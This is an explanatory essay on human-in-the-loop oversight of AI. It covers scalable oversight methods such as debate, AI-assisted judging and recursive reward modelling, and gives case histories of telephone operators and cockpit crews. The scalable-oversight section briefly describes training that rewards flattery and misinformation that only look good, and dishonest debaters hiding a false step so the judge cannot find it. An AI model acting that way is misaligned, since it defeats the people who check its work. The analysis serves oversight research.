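# Why plans for AI oversight keep assuming humans will stay in the loop

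## What it means for a human to be in the loop

Most plans for supervising powerful AI systems reserve a role for a person, who approves the system's actions, decides which of two arguing models is right, or handles the cases that the system escalates. People were also supposed to keep a role in telephone switching, airline cockpits and stock trading, but many of them have since disappeared from that work. The people who plan AI oversight may be making the same mistake, though some human roles outlived decades of automation and some forecasters predicted the end of human roles far too early. Whether they are mistaken also depends on what "in the loop" means, because people use the phrase for quite different arrangements.

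### In the loop, on the loop, and checkpoints

The metaphor of a human in the loop comes from control engineering. *Humanwashing* (2026), a critique of the phrase, points to a diagram by the engineer Thomas Sheridan and colleagues as perhaps one of the earliest to show such a loop. In the diagram, a sensor and an actuator form one circuit, and a longer circuit lets a person monitor, operate or reprogram them. Other fields then took up the phrase. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces three lineages. In aviation the human in the loop prevents accidental harm, in the debate over autonomous weapons the human authorises consequential actions, and in machine learning the human supplies feedback that trains the model.

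A system has a *human in the loop* if it cannot complete an action until a person acts or approves. An old elevator with an attendant works this way, because the car stays put until the attendant works the lever. With a *human on the loop*, the system runs by itself while a person watches and can intervene, like a push-button elevator monitored by a lobby guard with a panel of lights and an emergency stop. A *human checkpoint* is narrower, a particular point in a process where a person must look and can stop what happens next. An elevator that drives itself between floors but waits at each stop for an attendant to look at the doorway and release the doors has one checkpoint per stop.

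The elevator also shows that whether a human is "in the loop" depends on how the task is defined. In their law review article *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) observe that if the task is moving the car to a requested floor, the operators who used to be in the loop are now out of it. If the task includes deciding when to call the car and where to send it, the passenger is still in the loop and makes most of the decisions. So anyone can keep a human in the loop by defining the task more broadly. A fair comparison between an old industry and an AI plan has to define the task equally broadly for both.

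Researchers also disagree about whether a person who contributes nothing counts as being in the loop. Crootof and colleagues deliberately include such people, because laws often put people into automated processes without making sure they can do anything there. Their definition also includes some people whom others would place on the loop. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view. It describes a person who must approve every output as a gate, says that a gate provides no oversight when approval is routine, and treats proper oversight as a way of being on the loop. It seems cleaner to use the terms only for the arrangement and to treat whether the person in it does any good as an empirical question.

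To make finer distinctions, engineers still use the ten-level scale from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of the remote control of underwater vehicles.

| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole job, up to handing it to the computer to carry out |
| 2 | The computer helps by working out the options |
| 3 | The computer also suggests an option, which the person need not follow |
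| 4 | The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not do it |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and tells the person in time to stop it |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and then tells the person what it did |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if asked |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if it decides to |
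| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell anyone |

Up to level 5, the person is in the loop, and nothing happens without them. At level 6, the person is on the loop. The machine acts unless they stop it, so their inattention lets an action proceed instead of preventing it. At higher levels, the person learns of an action too late to prevent it, or never learns of it.

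### Performer, checker, answerer

The levels describe who decides and who acts, but not who takes the blame. A person in an automated system can be a *performer*, who does the task, a *checker*, who reviews it, or an *answerer*, who is accountable for it. The elevator attendant was all three, since he drove the car, watched the doorway, and had to explain himself if the doors closed on somebody. Automation can remove a person from one role without removing them from the others. Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons lawmakers put people into automated decisions, some as modest as slowing things down or preserving jobs, and they list correcting errors separately from bearing accountability.

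Performing a task and checking it are separate roles, and people can keep the second after software takes over the first. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to flag benefit fraud, charge people with it and start taking money from their wages, with no human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of these determinations were wrong, compared with 44% where a person had reviewed the case. The comparison is loose because the reviewed cases may have differed from the others, and reviewers who let through that many false accusations were checking poorly. Still, after a class action, the state committed to involving a person in every fraud determination, which restored a human check on the software's decisions.

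The reverse happened on the destroyer USS *John McCain*, where someone remained answerable although the crew had lost the means to check. In 2017 the ship collided with another vessel and ten sailors died. The captain had switched an error-prone navigation system to manual mode, unaware that this removed safeguards and let helmsmen transfer steering control without knowing it. The notice showing which station had control was in type so small that neither helmsman noticed the mix-up. The Navy charged the captain with homicide. Crootof and colleagues borrow the term "liability sponge" for a person who takes the blame without having had any real power over the outcome.

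The distinction between performer, checker and answerer affects how far each industry's history bears on AI. Plans for AI oversight give up the human performer, since the AI is meant to do the work. They rely on a human checker, and often on an answerer. If telephone operators disappeared as performers, that is weak evidence against such plans. The disappearance of people whose job was to check would be much stronger evidence. The most worrying history might be one in which a named person stayed in the post while the checking lapsed, because to outsiders the oversight would seem to have survived.

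### What there is to check, and how

*Scalable oversight* is the research field that studies how to check an AI's work when that work is beyond the checker. It starts from reinforcement learning from human feedback, the ordinary way of training a chatbot with human ratings. People compare several answers from a model and mark the best one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. Developers then train the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The human contribution is already indirect, because the reward model does most of the scoring.

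The method depends on raters who can tell good work from bad. When they cannot, training may reward work that only looks good, including misinformation and flattery, as Jain, Bridgers and colleagues explain in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of an AI that writes legal contracts several thousand pages long. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify one, and training requires many such judgments.

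Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI whose work they could not judge unaided. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) describes the aim as finding ways for models to help people make difficult decisions with confidence. Google DeepMind prefers "amplified oversight" because "scalable" can also mean covering many inputs.

The simplest such method is AI-assisted judging. A second model reads the contract and points to a few lines that look wrong, and the lawyer decides whether they are. The person still gives the verdict, but on material that a machine selected. Jain and colleagues also tried dividing the cases between people and an AI. The AI judged the accuracy of 1,918 sentences, 50 times each, and its confidence was measured as the share of usable judgments that agreed. People rated only the 280 sentences on which confidence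 was 0.62 or lower, and the combination was more accurate than either people or the AI alone. Under this arrangement, people review only the cases where the AI is unsure, so they never see the errors it makes confidently.

A critique can be wrong too, and the lawyer may be unable to tell. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a response to this problem called *debate*, a zero-sum game between two AI systems. Both receive a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a limit. A *judge*, the person or weaker model whose verdict the method relies on, then picks the winner. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks.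 The exchange continues until it reaches a statement that the judge can assess correctly and one side has nothing useful to add. The method depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

If the claim holds, a judge can settle questions far too large to examine in full. The full case for an answer is a tree of every possible argument and counterargument. A debate follows a single path through that tree, and strong opponents have every reason to steer it towards the weakest point. Irving and colleagues formalised this by replacing the human with *H*, an algorithm that returns true or false in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question *q*. If *H* answers alone, it can handle the class of problems called P. If an AI supplies a solution *x* and *H* only checks it, the condition becomes ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*), "there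 is an *x* that *H* accepts", and the class is NP. If an opponent can reply, the condition becomes ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*), meaning Alice has a statement that wins whatever Bob says back. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal debate covers PSPACE, the class of all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

Counting primes shows the mechanism. Alice states how many primes there are below some enormous number, and how many of them are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. She splits that half again and he chooses again, until they disagree about a single number. The judge does some addition and subtraction along the way, then tests that number for primality.

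Irving and colleagues call these results analogies, and real arguments may not split so neatly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater breaks a claim into many parts, one of them false, so that neither debater knows which one it is. The honest debater then can't show the judge a specific error.

Task decomposition instead has the person answer or judge something hard with help on its simpler parts. In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question by combining answers to easier ones, and a model trained on the combined answers can then help with even harder questions. Recursive reward modelling uses human ratings to train helpers on simple subproblems, then uses those helpers on more difficult tasks. For the contract, one helper might check the definitions and another the payment terms, and a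 lawyer would use their findings to judge the whole. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes debate, in which a person judges competing explanations, from recursive reward modelling, which delegates parts of the judgement to learned evaluators. The paper considers it premature to rank such methods for deployed agents.

In their 2018 debate proposal, Irving and colleagues suggested training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most debates, because human time is expensive. After training, the AI can answer without a debate or a judge, so a human need not approve each thing it does. In the machine-learning lineage, then, the human is in the loop during training, and largely through a model that predicts their verdicts. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes the judge as either a human or a weaker model.

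### Three things the sentence can claim

"Humans will stay in the loop" can be a prediction, a requirement or an assumption made to simplify a model, and speakers rarely say which. In *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now*, Axios reports that technology leaders offer reassurance that there "will — and must — always be" humans in the loop, which combines a prediction with a requirement.

As a prediction, "humans will stay in the loop" is false if the humans are later removed, and not all practitioners make that prediction. In the interviews behind *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), nearly everyone agreed that human in the loop is today's default, but many expected a move to human on the loop, which is roughly the step from level 5 to level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. One interviewee, speaking of the energy industry, wanted people in the loop at the start and expected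 to "incrementally release the human" as confidence grew.

A requirement sets out what must happen, so events alone cannot prove it wrong, though people can ignore or repeal it. Another interviewee in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, who worked on defence surveillance, described a national law that requires humans to be responsible for lethal decisions and so rules out on-the-loop operation, however good the technology becomes. Crootof and colleagues note that more than forty government policies in the United States require human oversight of, or involvement in, algorithmic decisions.

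Irving and colleagues model the human judge as an algorithm, *H*, so that they can state a theorem without committing to a view about who will be judging in ten years. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) objects that an AI's advantage over people probably lies less in computation than in facts about the world that people haven't learned, which a theory built on computing power leaves out. Jain and colleagues make a related complaint about standard methods for routing cases between people and machines, which treat the human as a "static oracle" although real raters change with practice and with the help they get. *H* is static too, and judges the ten-thousandth debate just as it judged the first. Because *H* is a modelling assumption, the theorem gives planners no reason to expect that a competent, attentive person will be the judge.

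We can check predictions that humans will stay in the loop against the histories of telephone exchanges, cockpits and trading floors, and against what forecasters said at the time. Where a plan requires humans to stay, or assumes it for convenience, we need other evidence: the wording of plans and laws, experiments on people who monitor machines or judge AI more capable than themselves, records of how users supervise AI agents at work, and theories of why human checks last or disappear.

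## Telephone operators: a case history, 1889 to 1978

For most of the twentieth century, American telephone companies employed people to do work a machine could already do. Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented an automatic telephone switch in 1889. AT&T, whose Bell System of regional companies came to dominate American telephone service, did not replace its last local operators until 1978, on Santa Catalina Island off California. In between, an AT&T engineer and an economist each expected operators to remain important to the work. Both were wrong, although several of their reasons were good.

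### What an operator did

In a large city, most local calls went through two operators. When a caller lifted the receiver, a lamp lit up on an "A" board. The A operator answered, asked for the number and usually passed the call to an operator at a "B" board, who rang the other telephone and completed the connection. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) reports that at busy times an A operator might connect 200 to 300 calls an hour and a B operator 800 to 1,000. The A operator was slower partly because she also monitored the call, timed it and wrote the ticket the company used to bill the caller. Other operators looked up numbers, built long-distance connections, or helped callers who had a wrong number or a faulty line.

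In the early decades the job was even broader. *Goodbye, Operator* (Price, 2019) describes operators who knew their 50 to 100 assigned customers by name. If nobody answered a call, the operator might try to find the person around town, or take a message and ring again later. Operators also made wake-up calls, gave out the weather and sports scores, and sent for the police or a doctor in an emergency.

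Strowger's switch automated only the operator's work of connecting calls. It couldn't find a doctor or explain to a confused caller what had gone wrong. Each digit a caller entered sent electrical pulses to the exchange, where they moved selectors, digit by digit, to the right line. The first version had pushbuttons for the hundreds, tens and units, and the caller pressed each one as many times as the digit required. The dial came in 1896.

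### Ninety years of adoption

The first commercial exchange with Strowger's system opened in La Porte, Indiana, on 3 November 1892. Bell wasn't interested, and the early buyers were independent companies, which entered the business after Bell's original patents expired in 1894 and served mainly small towns and rural areas. Buckley (1912), in *Telegraph and Telephone Matters in America and Europe*, counted about 300,000 automatic telephones in America, some 4% of the total, all on independent networks. Buckley was the chief electrician of New Zealand's Post and Telegraph Department, which had sent him abroad to find out what it should buy.

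Historians give different dates for Bell's first automatic office. Feigenbaum and Gross say that a Bell company installed AT&T's first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919, although their chart of the share of Bell telephones with dials starts in 1913. Price dates Bell's first fully automated office to 10 December 1921.

These dates probably mark different events. Bell companies were buying independents, and at first they removed any automatic equipment they acquired. Conklin (2008), in *Why the Bell System Opposed the Automatic Dial Telephone, Part I*, explains that subscribers objected, and that some cities, including Los Angeles, approved the purchase only on condition that the dials stayed. Bell therefore had dial subscribers before it had installed any dials. Norfolk would then be the first dial system Bell installed itself. The 1921 date fits the first office with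 the panel system, a switch AT&T's engineers had developed for big cities. In Bell Telephone News (1920), a company magazine, AT&T engineers Bancroft Gherardi and Harry Charlesworth expected the first installations early in 1921. In June 1921, the Bureau of Standards' *Telephone Service* (1921) still described the panel system as practically new.

After that, dials spread steadily, with pauses for the Depression and the Second World War. The number of operators followed a quite different path.

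| Year | Bell telephones with dials | Operators in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | – | about 178,000 |
| 1930 | 32% | nearly 190,000 |
| 1940 | 60% | – |
| About 1950 | – | about 342,000 |
| 1960 | – | under 250,000 |
| 1984 | All, since 1978 | 40,000 |
| About 2019 | All | 1,460 |

The operator counts come from Price, except the one for 1930, which comes from Feigenbaum and Gross. They aren't strictly comparable, because the 1930 and 2019 figures cover only operators in the telephone or telecommunications industry, while some of the others may include people who ran private switchboards in hotels and offices. But these differences are too small to explain the pattern. The number of operators kept rising for about thirty years after Bell began to replace them, because people were making so many more calls. Anyone judging the job's prospects from the national headcount in 1950 would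 have thought it safe.

Local figures showed the job losses earlier. Feigenbaum and Gross used newspaper reports to date the "cutover", the day an exchange switched to dialling, in hundreds of cities, and compared telephone employment before and after. In cities of up to 100,000 people, a cutover lowered the logarithm of the number of operators by 0.44. That is a fall of about 36%, though they describe it as nearly half. Younger operators lost their jobs more often than older ones, which is consistent with the remaining work being harder. Their companion study, *Answering the Call of Automation* (2020), traced individual operators through the census. A decade later, those whose exchanges had switched to dialling were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations or out of work. Later cohorts of young women found other jobs, many of them clerical.

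### Carty's forecast, 1910

In September 1910, telephone engineers from 22 European countries met in Paris to discuss whether exchanges should be manual, automatic or semi-automatic. Hungarian, Austrian and Bavarian delegates spoke well of automatic service. Then John J. Carty, AT&T's chief engineer, who had started as a boy operator in Boston, argued against it.

Conklin recounts that Carty opposed automatic exchanges mostly on grounds of cost and quality. He argued that the equipment was too expensive to buy and maintain, and that it performed unacceptably. It saved less labour than its promoters claimed, he said, so an automatic exchange cost more per year than a manual one. It also made subscribers do the operator's work. Carty insisted on planning twenty or thirty years ahead, and he judged the automatic system "more unsuitable when considered with respect to the demands of the future".

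He wanted a semi-automatic exchange instead. The caller would tell an operator the number, and she would key it into a machine that made the connection. Every call would have had a human in the loop, since nothing happened until she pressed the keys. Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing arm, started a trial at its New York headquarters that November, and it went well.

Buckley heard two further reasons from AT&T's engineers when he toured American exchanges in 1911. They believed the public liked having an operator to turn to when a call went wrong. They also pointed to the many ways of charging for calls in large cities. Operators used marks on the switchboard to track who had paid for what, and full automation would have meant reviewing the whole system of charges.

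In 1910, the reasons about cost and quality had real support, at least for big cities. AT&T had begun studying full automation in 1900, and early pilot systems "did not permit any material savings or better service than manual", according to an internal history quoted by Feigenbaum and Gross. Machines took about another decade to match operators on speed and error rates. AT&T was judging a rival's product, though, and Buckley found independent companies in Dayton and Grand Rapids running automatic exchanges to everyone's apparent satisfaction, but on much simpler networks than New York's. The point about charges was also sound. The German Post Office, which favoured automatic exchanges, told Buckley that it couldn't install them in Berlin until the law changed, because subscribers there could choose between several ways of paying and switch often.

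The claim about what subscribers wanted was much weaker, and evidence against it already existed. In Munich, about 60% of people disliked the automatic system when it arrived, around 1909. About two years later, Buckley reported, fewer than 2% still objected. American subscribers told him they liked getting through quickly and having no operator "butting in" on the line.

Carty's worst mistake was to conclude that automatic switching would become less suitable as the network grew. He had good evidence only that it was not yet ready for New York. In 1912 J. Orchiston, New Zealand's chief telegraph engineer, looked at Buckley's evidence and wrote that full automation "seems destined to become the system of the future". Orchiston had an easier problem because he was considering Wellington, not Manhattan. But he took into account that engineers were improving the machines. Carty seems to have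 left this out of his forecast, even though his own department was making some of the improvements.

From 1915 AT&T tried semi-automatic operation on the public at three central offices in Newark, New Jersey. Operators took numbers from callers and keyed them into the new machinery. Carty had put forward this arrangement as the better permanent design, but Gherardi and Charlesworth explain that at Newark it let the engineers test the machines without teaching subscribers a new way to call. Replacing the operators would not take a new invention, since Buckley had noted that Western Electric's semi-automatic system was also suitable for fully automatic operation.

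In 1917, AT&T began advising its companies to adopt mechanical switching for local calls in large cities with several exchanges. Its engineers expected to need 70 to 80% fewer operators. A Bell System paper, *Machine Switching Telephone System for Large Metropolitan Areas* (1923), describes a system that makes most connections without an operator.

### What changed AT&T's mind

Feigenbaum and Gross find three pressures in the company's records from the late 1910s: the complexity of manual service, a shortage of suitable operators, and rising wages.

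The complexity came from the size of the network. A network of *n* subscribers has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible connections, because each subscriber can call *n* − 1 others and each pair is counted once. For 45,000 subscribers, that is about 1.01 billion. Adding one subscriber creates 45,000 more, and doubling the network to 90,000 subscribers raises the total to about 4.05 billion. In 1920, New York had nearly a million telephones on about ninety central offices.

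As a city's telephone network grew, operators had to reach more switchboard positions, learn more exchange names and pass more calls through intermediate lines. Feigenbaum and Gross therefore treat the cost of manual service as growing roughly with the square of the number of subscribers, even though nobody wired a separate connection for each pair of subscribers and most pairs never spoke.

That probably overstates it. In the census figures they reproduce, the number of telephones in the United States grew about fivefold between 1902 and 1917, before Bell's conversion began, so the number of possible pairs of telephones would have grown about 24-fold. Yet the industry's employees per million calls fell from 15.5 to 12.0. These national totals could hide rising costs in the big cities, because they combine thousands of village exchanges with a few enormous ones and include linemen and clerks.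 The order in which cities converted is better evidence. By 1940, 98% of the fifty largest cities in the sample had at least some dial service, against 31% of those ranked 101 to 500 and 7% of the smaller ones.

The independents, however, had begun with small towns. Price quotes the telephone historian Milton Mueller, who points out that the early automatic systems also became more expensive per customer as networks grew. Figures from the German Post Office may explain both patterns. It told Buckley that automatic exchanges paid for themselves below about 200 subscribers, where the alternative was to employ someone to sit up all night, and again above about 3,500, but that operators were cheaper in between at the prices it was paying.

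AT&T also struggled to find and keep operators. Turnover at one point reached 80,000 a year, according to the company's annual report for 1919, and the many inexperienced recruits damaged the service. An AT&T memorandum from 1930 warned that if growth continued, the company would soon need most of the young women in American cities. AT&T had made the problem worse by hiring only women who met narrow demographic and behavioural criteria.

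Price thinks that wage inflation during and after the First World War was probably the most important factor. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that cities where more young women had jobs, their stand-in for a tight labour market, converted sooner. These views are compatible, because a national rise in wages could have led head office to start automating, while where it started depended on the size of each city.

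### Why it still took sixty years

These pressures explain why AT&T began automating, but not why the last operator-run local exchange survived until 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross argue that the change took so long because almost everything else in the business depended on call switching. They call this kind of task an *integral task*.

Callers in a large city asked for an exchange by name and then gave four digits, as in "Pennsylvania 5280". A dial with only numerals could not send "Pennsylvania". AT&T put letters on the dial as well, so that a caller dialled P, E, N and then 5280, and reprinted the directory with the first three letters of each exchange name printed prominently. Gherardi and Charlesworth wrote that before this, nobody knew of a satisfactory numbering system for cities such as New York and Chicago. Carty had no solution to this problem when he spoke in Paris, which makes his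 caution about large cities look more reasonable.

Numbering was one of dozens of such changes. Dial service needed new telephones and sometimes new buildings. Someone had to take over the A operator's billing tickets, and emergency calls needed a new route. Bell companies used newspapers, radio announcements and demonstrations to teach subscribers to dial. They also had to get regulators to approve new prices.

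Feigenbaum and Gross use a small model to show how this can block automation altogether. A firm carries out *n* activities. Each one requires a task of its own and also the integral task, which all of them share. Leaving aside some scaling, the cost of activity *i* is

1 − ½α(γ₀ + γᵢ) − β · 1(γ₀ = γᵢ)

Here γ₀ is 1 if the firm has automated the integral task and 0 if people still do it, and γᵢ is defined the same way for the activity's own task. Automating either task saves ½α. The last term is a saving of β that the firm gets only when both tasks use the same method, whether manual or automatic.

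Suppose α is 0.2 and β is 0.15. If people do everything, the activity costs 1 − 0.15 = 0.85. If the firm automates only the integral task, it saves 0.1 but loses the 0.15 benefit of matching methods, so the cost rises to 0.90. If it automates both tasks, the cost falls to 0.65. Whenever β is larger than ½α, automating the integral task alone raises the total cost, even if the machine is cheaper than the person at that task. The firm therefore has to automate both tasks at once, and since each automated task also has a fixed cost, it may be unable to justify that until the machines improve or the market grows.

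The model shows that such a trap is possible, but not that AT&T was in one. The employment records at least suggest that the whole operation changed, since telephone companies had fewer operators and electricians after a cutover, and more clerks, mechanics and electrical engineers. The model also makes Carty's semi-automatic exchange look more sensible than it does in hindsight. By keeping an operator between the caller and the machine, AT&T could automate the connection without changing telephones, directories, charges or habits.

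Telephone companies automated small exchanges last because they had the least to gain there. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that the savings grew with the square of a market's size, so a machine that was well worth buying for Chicago might need decades of improvement before it was worth buying for a village. Santa Catalina had about 2,000 residents when its exchange was automated.

### Baker's forecast, 1964

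By 1964 dialling was normal, and the number of operators had fallen by more than a quarter from its mid-century peak. Price quotes Elizabeth Faulkner Baker, an economist at Barnard College, as writing that the decline in operators' relative importance "may be nearing an end". She thought so because operators still handled credit card calls, directory enquiries, conference calls and long-distance calls from telephone booths, and she expected that "in the foreseeable future no machines will be devised" to deal with such a variety.

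The next year Bell opened its first permanent fully electronic exchange, in Succasunna, New Jersey. Price presents the opening as the moment when events overtook her, which is a little unfair. The fall in the number of operators, from just under 250,000 in 1960 to 40,000 in 1984, refuted what she had said about credit card calls. The new exchange did not, because it replaced electromechanical equipment that was already making connections automatically.

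Baker described the work accurately, and the record up to then supported her, since operators had kept the irregular calls through more than forty years of conversion. Her first sentence was suitably cautious ("it is possible", "may be"). Her second was weaker because she inferred from the fact that no machine could do this work that none would in the foreseeable future. She might also have noticed that the remaining work came in separate kinds, so engineers could automate one type of call without building a machine that handled them all, and leave the others to a smaller staff.

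Carty and Baker made much the same error half a century apart. Both judged future machines by the limits of the ones they knew. Two forecasts can't show how common the error is, and these two are well known partly because they failed.

### How far the history applies to oversight

Operators mainly did the work themselves, while plans for AI oversight rely on people who check work. For checkers, the telephone figures are mildly encouraging. An automated exchange still needed people to make sure it was working, and after a cutover to one, the number of managers and service inspectors in a city's telephone business rose slightly, from a low base, while the number of operators fell.

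Baker's operators are a closer match for many oversight plans, which have the machine handle ordinary cases and pass the difficult ones to a person. By 1964, handling the difficult cases was roughly an operator's job. That job lasted for decades, then shrank by more than four-fifths in about twenty years as machines came to handle the difficult cases too. This is a reason to worry about any plan that depends on people handling exceptions for the long term.

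Telephone calls were also unusually easy to check. A caller who reached the wrong house knew it within seconds, and the mistake did little harm. When AT&T removed the operator, subscribers could dial and check their calls themselves. A person who receives a long legal contract from an AI has no comparable way to tell that it is wrong.

The ninety-year timetable may not apply to AI. From 1913 AT&T was in effect a regulated monopoly, and regulators limited its return on capital. Feigenbaum and Gross argue that this didn't cause the delay, because the rules rewarded investment in equipment and because Britain and Australia took about as long under different arrangements. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976, and Australia did the same in 1912 and 1991. But state postal services ran the telephones in both countries, so neither had a competitive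 market. The American independents, which did have to compete, were using automatic switches 27 years before Norfolk, partly because their networks were simpler. AI developers also compete hard with one another and would be unwise to count on having as long as AT&T did.

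## Airliner crews: a case history of removal that stopped at two pilots

The flight engineer on a large airliner spent much of each flight watching dials for signs of trouble, so the history of that job is better evidence than the telephone operator's about what happens to people who check machines. An airliner crossing an ocean in the 1940s might have had five people in the cockpit: two pilots, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Airlines later removed the other three but have kept both pilots, even though autopilots now do most of the flying.

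### From five seats to two

| Crew member | Work | What took it over |
|---|---|---|
| Radio operator | Exchanged messages with the ground, often in Morse code | Voice radios that pilots could work from their seats |
| Navigator | Worked out the aircraft's position, especially over oceans | Inertial navigation, which calculates position from measured acceleration, and later satellites |
| Flight engineer | Ran and watched the engines, fuel, electrical and pressurisation systems | Simpler jet engines, automatic controls and computerised warnings |

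The radio operator and the navigator supplied information, and they had little left to do once pilots could talk to controllers themselves and read their position off a display. Removing the flight engineer took longer because people disagreed for decades about whether the job was necessary.

Airliner crews grew before they shrank. American rules required only one pilot until 1931, Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) historian Nick Komons recounts in the agency's staff magazine, *World* (1981). An executive at Colonial Airways, whose flights averaged just over seven passengers, complained that a crew of pilot, copilot, steward and radio operator would be "an economic absurdity". The government soon required a copilot on larger airliners anyway.

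Pan American added a mechanic in 1933 because it flew to places in Latin America where few people could repair an aircraft. TWA put a flight engineer on its Boeing 307s in 1940 to take over part of the pilots' mechanical work, even though regulators had approved the aircraft for two pilots.

After the Second World War, pilots argued that the new four-engine airliners gave them too much to attend to. They counted 188 instruments, levers and switches on the two-engine DC-3, 343 on the DC-4 and 445 on the DC-6. The Lockheed Constellation had 629, but its flight engineer looked after 395 of them. That left the pilots with 234, just over half as many as on the DC-6.

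A series of crashes in 1947 gave the pilots their chance. The next year the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then wrote the safety rules, required a flight engineer on every four-engine airliner weighing more than 80,000 pounds. Komons rightly calls this rule odd. The lack of a flight engineer had not caused any of the crashes, and the weight limit exempted the DC-4, the plane involved in most of them. The DC-6 had no engineer's station, so the engineer rode in a jump seat, out of reach of the controls. The Board replied that the engineer would still provide an extra pair of eyes. The rule created the kind of empty role that Crootof and colleagues describe in laws on algorithms.

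### What the flight engineer watched

The 1948 rule did not specify whether flight engineers should be pilots or mechanics, and some airlines hired pilots while others hired mechanics. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) and the flight engineers' union then fought over who would fill the position. A pilot recalled that crews on one airline drew chalk lines on the cockpit floor to mark who was responsible for what.

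With jets about to arrive, the dispute threatened to stop Eastern Air Lines from flying, and in January 1958 the president appointed an emergency board to investigate. Cole, Wallen and Whiting (1958) wrote in *Report to the President by the Emergency Board* that Eastern's engineers monitored instruments for signs that an engine or another system was failing or about to fail, and reported those signs to the captain and to the ground mechanics who made the repairs. For much of the flight, an engineer's work was therefore almost entirely checking, although the job also included operating some of the machinery.

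Jets gave the flight engineer much less to monitor. They had no propellers, no cowl flaps and no cylinder heads to keep at the right temperature. Their pressurisation and de-icing systems were simpler, and many systems were automatic and had a backup. If one of a jet's four generators failed, a warning would appear and the other three would carry the load. The Air Force was already flying large jets without a flight engineer, including the tanker related to the Boeing 707.

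Cole and colleagues kept a third person on jets because the 1948 rule required one, and they treated that rule as fixed. They also thought jet pilots would need more help, because the aircraft flew faster, burned fuel quickly and would be joining crowded traffic. They recommended that the third person have pilot training, to share the flying duties and land the aircraft in an emergency. As the original checking work shrank, the board was in effect turning the engineer into a spare pilot. Engineers already in the job would keep their seniority and could train at the airline's expense.

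American Airlines tried to satisfy both unions and ended up with four people in the cockpit, three pilots and a mechanic. Other airlines did the same. The fourth person had no meaningful duties but drew full pay, and colleagues called them the "featherbird". According to the FAA's historian, it took nearly six years and a presidential commission to end the practice. The airlines had kept an idle crew member because a strike would have cost them more than the extra wages.

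In 1965 the FAA replaced the weight limit with a workload test, which required manufacturers to show that their proposed crew could do the work. That year the FAA approved the DC-9 for two pilots, and the Boeing 737 followed in 1967.

United Airlines nevertheless flew its 737s with three pilots. After a long trial, federal arbitrators found that two should eventually be enough but that a third would contribute to safety while the aircraft was new. In 1970 another panel required three for the length of United's next union contract, and three other airlines accepted the same arrangement. In 1971 Aloha Airlines won permission to use two, partly because it flew in fair weather and light traffic. Pilots at Wien, an Alaskan airline, went on strike over the third seat in 1977 and lost it two years later. United kept three pilots until 1981 (Key.Aero, *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*),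 by which time the 737 had been flying with two elsewhere for more than a decade.

### The task force of 1981

The dispute came to a head over the DC-9-80, a larger DC-9 with a digital system that could guide it through most of a flight. The FAA approved it for two pilots in August 1980, and ALPA objected. In March 1981 President Reagan gave three people 120 days to decide whether two pilots could safely fly the plane and the coming generation of jets. They were John McLucas, a former head of the FAA, Fred Drinkwater of NASA and Howard Leaf of the Air Force.

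ALPA argued that a third person made jets safer, though it did not contend that two-pilot jets were unsafe. Its reasoning was that pilots could become overloaded at unpredictable moments. The third person could look out for other aircraft, deal with distractions, catch errors and help if a pilot collapsed. ALPA also said that automation failed more often than manufacturers admitted and could add to the crew's work. Manufacturers and airlines replied that an underused third person would get bored and distract the others, and that two people coordinated better than three.

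The task force collected records of 230 accidents to American passenger jets between 1971 and 1980, and judged 74 of them to be crew-related. *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) gives the following rates.

| Accidents | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All, per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related, per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
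| All, per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related, per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Two-person crews look better on three rows and worse on the last. They look worse there because their flights were shorter. Dividing accidents per departure by accidents per hour gives the average hours per departure, which is 2.86 ÷ 3.09, or about 0.9, for two-person crews and 6.28 ÷ 3.47, or about 1.8, for three-person crews. Three-person crews' flights were about twice as long, so counting by the hour makes those crews look safer. The task force preferred to count by departure because most accidents happen near airports. Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant, and most of it came from turbulence injuries on Boeing 747s, injuries that have little to do with who is in the cockpit.

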